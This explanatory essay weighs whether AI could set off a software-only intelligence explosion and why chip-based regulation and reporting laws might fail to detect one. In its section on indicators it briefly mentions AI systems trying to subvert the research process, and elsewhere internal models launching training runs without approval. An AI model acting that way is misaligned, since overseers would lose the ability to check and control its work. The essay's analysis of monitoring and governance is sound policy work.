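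A company might try to make up for weak returns by running millions of agents at once. Naam argues in the second essay that this mostly makes the work faster. In the experiments Naam reviews, extra agents finish many problems sooner, but on harder problems the benefit of each added agent shrinks quickly and may fall to zero.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains when agents shared their results in a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of communicating agents did as well as four times as many agents working separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Teams could also reliably solve a task that no single agent could, so communication did more than speed up the work. In another test, agents tried to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits.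 A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human entry and 3,160 for the best of four agents working alone.

These gains required plenty of compute and a clear measure of progress. When compute was limited, separate agents could do better. This makes the result weaker evidence for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, where every additional agent takes compute from something else.

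Toby Ord's estimate falls between the two. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many total tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent used half as many, so the swarm could finish in half the time. Ten times as many agents give three to five times the benefit, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7 in Jones's growth equation. Ord had hoped for a lower figure. With λ in that range, r is above 1 only if β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is lower than λ. Swarm experiments therefore cannot determine whether r is above 1 without evidence on β.

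### Lambert's brakes

In the 2025 Interconnects article *State of play of AI progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert responds to *AI 2027* by describing several factors that would slow an intelligence explosion. One is the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence. Lambert gives the example of ChatGPT, which began as a single model and later also needed search, code execution and memory. The more layers a system has, the less a change to any one of them improves the whole.

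Lambert also thinks AI research is messier than optimising a score, because researchers explore their data, build intuitions and take risks on large training runs. When Lambert's team trained an open model called Tülu 3, a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples unexpectedly improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find and doubts that automated trial and error would produce many like it.

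A proponent who replied beneath the essay accepted much of this. In *AI 2027*, superhuman coding makes research only about five times as fast, and the proponent's guess was closer to three. The scenario also assumes that people working without AI would need about five years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that surpasses people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long that step takes and how much superhuman coding would shorten it.

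Later results in mathematics have weakened part of Lambert's argument. In 2025 Lambert saw no sign that language models would far surpass people in a field, as AlphaGo had done at Go. In 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, and a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. But a computer can check a proof, just as it can score a game of Go, so these results are little evidence of how well models would do messier work that is harder to check.

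Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, offers a social explanation for the alarm inside AI companies. Staff who were already anxious about AI now watch thousands of agents doing fairly productive work around them. This may explain why insiders worry, but it is not evidence about recursive self-improvement. Outsiders have also made large errors by underestimating AI progress. Williams recalls that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025.

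### Thorstad and the burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth premises lack support. Thorstad addresses a strong version of the hypothesis, in which the general intelligence of AI systems grows at an accelerating rate through self-improvement until it causes a discontinuity in human history. In Thorstad's view, a claim of such extraordinary growth needs correspondingly strong evidence, and the classic arguments do not provide it. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, for example, assumes that the returns to intelligence do not diminish, which is the point in dispute. Thorstad cites bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding ideas as reasons to doubt the premise. In several fields, Thorstad adds, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

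A post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows how diminishing returns would limit growth. If machines improve at a rate proportional to the logarithm of their intelligence, as chess programs might, a machine with 1,000 units of intelligence gains only three times as many units a month as one with 10. If the smaller machine grows by 23% a month, the larger one grows by 0.7%. Machines would keep improving, but only slightly faster than linearly.

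The chess example depends on the units because, as Ord pointed out, chess ratings are logarithmic. Estimates of r partly avoid this problem. Most central estimates are above 1, which gives the premise some empirical support, though less when chips are held fixed.

Thorstad's demand for evidence is easier to meet for a modest version of the hypothesis. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims about growth, calling them contentious but worth taking seriously. The explosion that Chan and colleagues describe, with years of progress in months, could end after nine doublings of efficiency, or about a 500-fold improvement. Proponents of this version need evidence that returns hold up over that range, not indefinitely.

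Anandi Hattiangadi, another philosopher, goes further and calls it baseless to claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 through self-improvement. Hattiangadi argues that nobody can say what operations a machine would carry out to build a smarter one, because anyone who knew would already have built it. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this argument would also rule out forecasting any technology before someone had invented it. A forecaster can extrapolate from rates of improvement without knowing which inventions will sustain them, and this gives the forecast a basis even though it may be badly wrong.

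### Getting better at AI research and little else

The loop needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow" capabilities, the ones that help to improve algorithms. It could therefore run without any improvement in the "broad" capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy, such as managing a hospital ward or negotiating a contract.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much of each efficiency gain they pick up, and on how that share changes. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition

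loop strength + s > 1

Here the loop strength is the total strength of the feedback loops through narrow capabilities. The term s is the percentage change in how strongly broad capabilities respond to efficiency when efficiency rises by 1%. If the response stays constant, s is zero and broad capabilities accelerate whenever efficiency does. If efficiency gains help less and less with broad tasks, s is negative.

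Suppose the loop strength is 1.2 and s is −0.3. Each doubling of efficiency then makes software progress 15% faster but reduces the response of broad capabilities to that progress by 19%, so broad progress slows by about 7%. After ten doublings, software is improving four times as fast as at the start and broad capabilities half as fast, so an AI company would record an explosion in its training efficiency while its customers saw a slowdown.

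Cunningham and colleagues guess that s is close to zero, because capability has risen fairly steadily with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. But this evidence comes from benchmarks, which mostly contain well-specified tasks, and it shows the effect of adding compute. Software improvements found by AI might help with a smaller range of tasks than added compute does, particularly if the other tasks need data that nobody has collected.

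Proponents reply that AI research needs broad skill. Researchers have to choose questions, judge ambiguous results, work with messy data and decide when to abandon an approach. An AI that could do all of this better than people would not be a narrow optimiser.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment that supports the premise of that reply. AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed. Their skill at well-defined tasks was not enough for open-ended research.

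If AI needs broad skills to keep improving its own software, an eventual intelligence explosion would be broad, but it would also be further away than today's rapid progress in code and mathematics suggests. An explosion in narrower skills remains possible if AI can drive most software progress through the part of research that computers can check.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks automated AI research will produce general results. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that learning methods spread beyond the tasks that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems. Patel grants that GPT-6 is still uneven, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot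 do a video editor's job. But it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did, and he expects automated research to fit a similar advance into one year.

Cindy Wu objected that turning a vague goal into a measure that AI cannot game is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as the error in predicting unseen text or the speed at which a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also commissioned a comparison of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In that comparison, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering text and writing synthetic data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

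The history of general methods is good evidence that s is not strongly negative, but it is weaker evidence for work that leaves little written record, because filtering data cannot recover knowledge that was never in it. The gap between code and video editing also suggests that broad capabilities could arrive well after narrow ones, even if both eventually accelerate.

### Which precedent fits AI

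Engineers have long used chips to design better chips, and no explosion has followed. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because density doubled more than twenty times over that period while research effort doubled only about four times. Measured in the same way as software, chips therefore have an r (doublings of output per doubling of research effort) of about 5, higher than most estimates for AI. The figure is somewhat inflated, because better chips also made the designers more productive. If half of the growth in total design effort came from better tools,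 r would be about 2.6.

Chips never set off an explosion because they could not replace the engineers who improved them, not because returns were low. Better chips helped engineers, but companies had to keep hiring. Proponents say AI is different because no earlier technology could replace so much of the labour that improves it. Sceptics can still point out that even with very high returns, a technology cannot accelerate on its own while people supply most of the research effort, and people still do much of that work in AI.

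The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI research to follow a more recent precedent, software engineering. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies ship products somewhat faster, but the benefits to users are unclear and the companies still need engineers. Narayanan expects AI to take over research tasks once people understand them well enough to specify them, while people move to the hard-to-define work between tasks. If researchers all rely on similar models, their ideas may also become more alike, so each researcher could produce more while the field as a whole slowed down.

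AI has so far automated only part of software engineering, and proponents can expect the same modest results at that stage as sceptics do. This experience is evidence against a sudden jump when AI writes the last tenth of the code. It is weaker evidence about an AI that also does the work between tasks, which Narayanan thinks people will keep doing.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, prefers mathematics as a precedent and describes how AI went from struggling with four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Ord has cautioned that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does because mathematicians mainly want to understand, while an AI company mainly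 wants a recipe that works. Patel adds that researchers had most of the ingredients of the transformer about two years before anyone combined them, and that persistent searching might have found it sooner.

The comparison with mathematics is good evidence that AI can quickly overtake experts at well-defined problems. It is less convincing on compute, because a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but testing a new training recipe may need a large experiment. Sceptics and proponents disagree about whether this need for compute would be a bottleneck.

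Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were already arguing over which precedents apply to AI in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson, an economist, compared AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, in which improvements spread across whole societies. Yudkowsky thought that a mind able to rewrite its own methods had no economic precedent. Neither could point to a company where AI did a measurable share of AI research. Such companies now exist, so their records can replace some of the argument by analogy.

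### The questions that divide them

| Question | What sceptics expect | What proponents expect | Observation that would shift the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong is the loop? | Each gain in capability adds too little to research to sustain the pace | The effect is growing and could soon be large enough | Company data on how much each new model raises research productivity |
| Do more agents solve harder problems? | They mostly finish the same problems sooner | Teams solve problems that single agents cannot | Tests on open-ended research with the same total compute for every team size |
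| Do gains in AI research spread? | They stay concentrated in work that computers can check | General learning methods improve nearly everything | The pace of progress on hard-to-check work as AI takes over more research |
| Will hard-to-automate tasks hold AI back? | People remain essential between automated tasks | AI learns those tasks too | Whether research speeds up sharply as the share led by AI nears 100% |
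| Will compute bottlenecks hold AI back? | Experiments run short of chips | Better choice of experiments saves enough compute | Software progress by teams whose compute does not grow |
| Does AI break with earlier technologies? | Progress keeps requiring more people and money | AI supplies the extra research effort itself | Whether the pace holds when a company stops adding staff and chips |

Naam wants the estimate of the loop's strength recalculated as new data arrive, and would be more impressed by swarms of agents if they found much better ways to divide up hard problems. Naam has also made predictions about newly released data from Anthropic, treating the data as a natural experiment.

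Lambert proposed watching how companies divide their chips between research and serving customers. If a little more research compute brought extremely rapid progress, companies should make serving customers a much lower priority, so a falling share of compute for research would support the sceptics. A post quoted in Naam's September essay has since reported that, according to Noam Brown, OpenAI ranks AI that can do AI research above models that sell. This counts against the sceptics, but a stated priority is weaker evidence than the share of chips used for research.

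Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but the results in mathematics led Patel to move the forecast to 2030 or sooner. The measures Patel proposes could also count against this view. If training became vastly more efficient but models mastered unfamiliar games no faster, the narrow scenario would look much more likely.

Narayanan predicts that even full automation of individual tasks will not suddenly change most cognitive jobs. Narayanan does not base this prediction on current agents' lack of creativity and judgement, which AI may soon overcome. The highest level of automation on Anthropic's scale was still at 0% in September 2026, so the prediction remains untested.

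The proponents' view is much harder to test in the version where an explosion depends on some mental ability that humanity has never been able to expand but AI could, such as learning far more from each experiment. The history of human research would then be weak evidence about what happens once AI expands that ability. If a new model failed to start an explosion, that would show only that this model was not good enough, and the next one might be. But the software-only hypothesis can be tested only for a limited time, because the stock of chips grows with each year that passes without an explosion. Once it has grown enough, rapid progress would no longer be evidence of what software can do alone.

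## Why rules based on chips might miss it

Much government oversight of advanced AI depends on chips. Governments restrict chip exports and write laws that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A software-only intelligence explosion would happen on a fixed stock of chips, so it would involve no new chip sales and might trigger no new legal duties.

### Why regulators chose compute

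The standard case for regulating AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Once someone publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and talent is hard to measure. Chips are physical objects, and only one user can use a given chip's capacity at a time. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them easier to govern:

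- Detectability: training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre, which uses a lot of power and is hard to hide.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they calculate.
- Concentrated supply: one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds.

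Specialised AI chips are also rare. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a specialised AI chip, so a government could track these chips without monitoring ordinary computers.

Compute also suits the way governments already control exports. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes how agencies write export controls as thresholds, enforce them by licensing shipments, and check compliance by auditing infrastructure. It criticizes policymakers for shifting from treating compute as a practical bottleneck for frontier research to treating it as a measure of danger.

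Domestic laws use compute in a similar way. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ and, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, focuses on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test its abilities.

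### What a fixed threshold stops measuring

This substitution works only while compute and capability rise together. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate the two with a simple model:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

Here i is the money invested in compute, b is the number of operations it buys, and p is the model's performance. The function f_h describes how much computation a dollar buys, and f_a describes how well algorithms turn computation into performance. In a software-only explosion, b stays constant and p rises because f_a improves. Export licences and chip registries record hardware, so they would show no change.

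Suppose that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the rate Chan and colleagues use, and that a law covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations. After 18 months, efficiency has doubled four times, so a run just below the threshold produces a model that would have needed 16 times as much compute at the start. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of Nvidia H100 chips a developer would need to train a model that matches the original threshold model in 90 days, if the chips ran at 30% of their top speed.

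| Months | Training efficiency | Original compute equivalent of a run at the threshold | H100s needed to match the original threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 10²⁶ | 43,000 |
| 4.5 | 2× | 2 × 10²⁶ | 22,000 |
| 9 | 4× | 4 × 10²⁶ | 11,000 |
| 13.5 | 8× | 8 × 10²⁶ | 5,400 |
| 18 | 16× | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2,700 |
| 36 | 256× | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 170 |

To keep covering models as capable as the original one, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to about 6 × 10²⁴ after 18 months. Policy has tended toward raising thresholds instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10²⁶ threshold as one that should rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

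A leading company that already trains above the compute threshold would still be covered. But regulators would get no warning of an acceleration from the threshold, because two models trained with the same compute 18 months apart fall into the same legal category, even if the later one is much more capable.

The 18-month figure depends on the rate of software progress, which is disputed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A 16-fold gain would take two and a half years at the slowest rate and eight months at the fastest. In the 17-month example of accelerating progress, the last 16-fold gain takes about three months. But the chip counts could fall more slowly than the table suggests, because many past innovations saved much less compute in small training runs than in large ones.

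Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. If efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, it would rise about sixfold between yearly reviews. In the last year of the 17-month example, it would rise about 220-fold.

Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a regulatory threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for each answer. It finds that every existing threshold depends on training compute and that none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model. The EU's code of practice counts a large increase in the compute used to run a model as a reason to reassess it, but only if the law already covers that model.

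### How the same capability spreads

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" lets each developer do more with the same budget. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware. By then, the companies with the most compute had moved on to much more capable systems.

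Some defenders of compute governance think it is enough to regulate the leading developers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that developers with more compute will probably stay ahead and can use their better models to protect society from weaker ones. On this view, rules would need to keep up with the most advanced models but would not have to keep every older capability out of reach forever.

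This reply is more convincing for computer security than for biology, because a better model can find and fix software flaws before others exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields may favour attackers so heavily that even a superior model cannot defend against them adequately. Chan and colleagues add that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute the vaccines.

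Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. If the efficiency of the leaders' software doubles steadily every 4.5 months, it grows by about 85% in four months. Near the end of the 17-month example, the software becomes more than 20 times as efficient in the same amount of time. If open models stayed four months behind, this faster progress would give the leaders a much larger technical advantage, but society would still have only four months to prepare for each new capability.

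### Research behind closed doors

Outsiders might not notice an acceleration until it was well under way. Companies use new models internally first, and most of the data that would reveal an acceleration never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a public release brings user reports, independent tests and scrutiny from competitors, none of which a model kept inside the company receives. The internal model may also have fewer safeguards and more access than the public version, including permission to launch training runs. In METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

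Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the laws and bills of 2025. The first is unclear scope. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, and to review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. A proposed federal law would block the release of models that had not complied, but would have no comparable way to stop companies from using them internally.

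Compliance rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between reviews. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company may not have to disclose this if it judged each change too small to matter. Under both state laws, the developer decides when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures.

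The remaining gap is that regulators often need some information before they can request more. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York will require developers to register, which will help officials identify the companies but not the models they use internally. In Europe, companies must give regulators detailed reports on models they put on the market. For models used only internally, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

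The state laws do set reporting deadlines. The table compares those deadlines with the growth in software efficiency, first at a steady pace and then in the last part of the 17-month example.

| Requirement | Time allowed or interval | Efficiency gain with steady 4.5-month doublings | Efficiency gain at the end of the 17-month example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident, New York | 72 hours | 2% | 16% |
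| Report a critical safety incident, California | 15 days | 8% | 94% |
| Summarise internal-use risks, both states | 3 months | 59% | 14-fold |
| Review the safety framework, both states | 1 year | 6-fold | 220-fold |

Both states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident deadlines are short even compared with the length of a burst, but they apply when something has gone wrong, and a sudden tenfold speedup in research is not in itself a safety incident.

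The quarterly summaries are more relevant. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's reporting rules as a continuous feedback loop. Kwon and Casper are more skeptical, because companies submit summaries without the underlying test data and neither law provides an independent way to check them. In the 17-month example, a summary in month 15 would describe software about 50 times as efficient as at the start, but by the time the next summary was due, the software would be more than 500 times as efficient.

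Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could catch errors or omissions that would not show up in a company's own summary, but would visit only once or twice during a 17-month burst.

### Indicators of an acceleration

More frequent reports would help only if they contained the right information. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify which indicators to report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, several of which could reveal an acceleration.

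| Indicator | Possible sign of acceleration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Large falls that continue year after year | Says nothing about the highest score a model can reach |
| Division of compute between activities | The company's own AI agents take a growing share | Customer demand also affects the division |
| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises as AI replaces paid labour | Chip prices and larger training runs also affect it |
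| Researchers' use of time | Staff spend less time on experiments and more on directing and checking AI | Company priorities may have changed |
| AI's role in major decisions | AI increasingly shapes which training runs go ahead | Staff may understate it |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | AI may launch large training runs alone | Actual practice may differ from the written rules |

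The other measures include AI performance on research tasks, the number of researchers, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert the research process. These incidents are more relevant to safety than to speed, but a company has a problem with both safety and speed if it automates its research faster than it can check the results.

The most useful warning sign of a software-only explosion is probably a change in how a company divides its compute. The company could move half its chips from serving customers to running AI systems that do research, without buying more chips. Compute's share of spending would be less informative, because it might not change at all during an explosion if the company kept the same chips and staff.

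Training efficiency would be easier to interpret than today, because a company that stopped enlarging its training runs would no longer get the gains that come from scale alone.

Companies already track much of their compute and spending, but publishing the data could reveal their strategy to rivals. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps only as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect each company better but could hide an acceleration at just one of them.

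Chan and colleagues also warn that many of the measures lag behind events. For example, AI might do nearly all the research while people still set its direction, which would limit its speed. Automating that last task could greatly accelerate progress but barely change the measured share of automated work. Companies might also understate automation for fear of government intervention. Chan and colleagues propose placing independent auditors inside the companies, who could check the figures and ask about changes that no indicator covers.

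### An explosion would still need the old chips

A software loop that needs no new chips would still run on existing ones. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's compute might support the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. At the same efficiency, someone with a thousandth of that compute could run only 20,000, and those researchers would have a thousandth of the chips for their experiments. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Governments therefore have a good idea where a software explosion would most likely start, even if they cannot tell when.

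How much control rules based on chips provide depends partly on how much compute new ideas require. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how much compute went into developing innovations used in open frontier models. Limiting developers to eight H100 chips, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of those innovations. This suggests that even very strict limits would leave room for useful research. But this figure counts minor and major improvements equally, and past researchers could borrow ideas from teams with far more compute.

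Controlling data centres is a powerful way to slow progress that depends on large experiments, but that dependence also makes a software-only explosion less likely. If small experiments are enough, an explosion is more likely and governments have less control over the research. They could still limit the number of AI systems doing the research, because each one needs chips to run.

For chip rules to work here, governments would have to regulate what existing chips do as well as who buys them. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, with the option to pause particular workloads. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research would also restrict how chips are used. Kwon and Casper mention a limit on the total compute a company can use to run an internal model before the model meets safety requirements.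 Such a limit would be hard to evade, but it might not correspond closely to risk.

Monitoring workloads is much harder than counting chips. An AI agent that writes training code for its developer may use a chip in much the same way as an agent that writes software for a customer. Inspectors might need access to confidential records to tell the two uses apart. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that could report or block certain workloads, or that would start a large training run only if several parties approved it. They call these mechanisms highly speculative and warn that they could threaten privacy and concentrate power. Chan and colleagues add that a government could misuse its powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

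Rules based on chips would also become less effective once an explosion had produced a highly capable model. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. If that model could do AI research, small groups could use it to find further improvements. Deleting the model would not reliably prevent this, because nobody could prove to a rival government that no copies remained. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.
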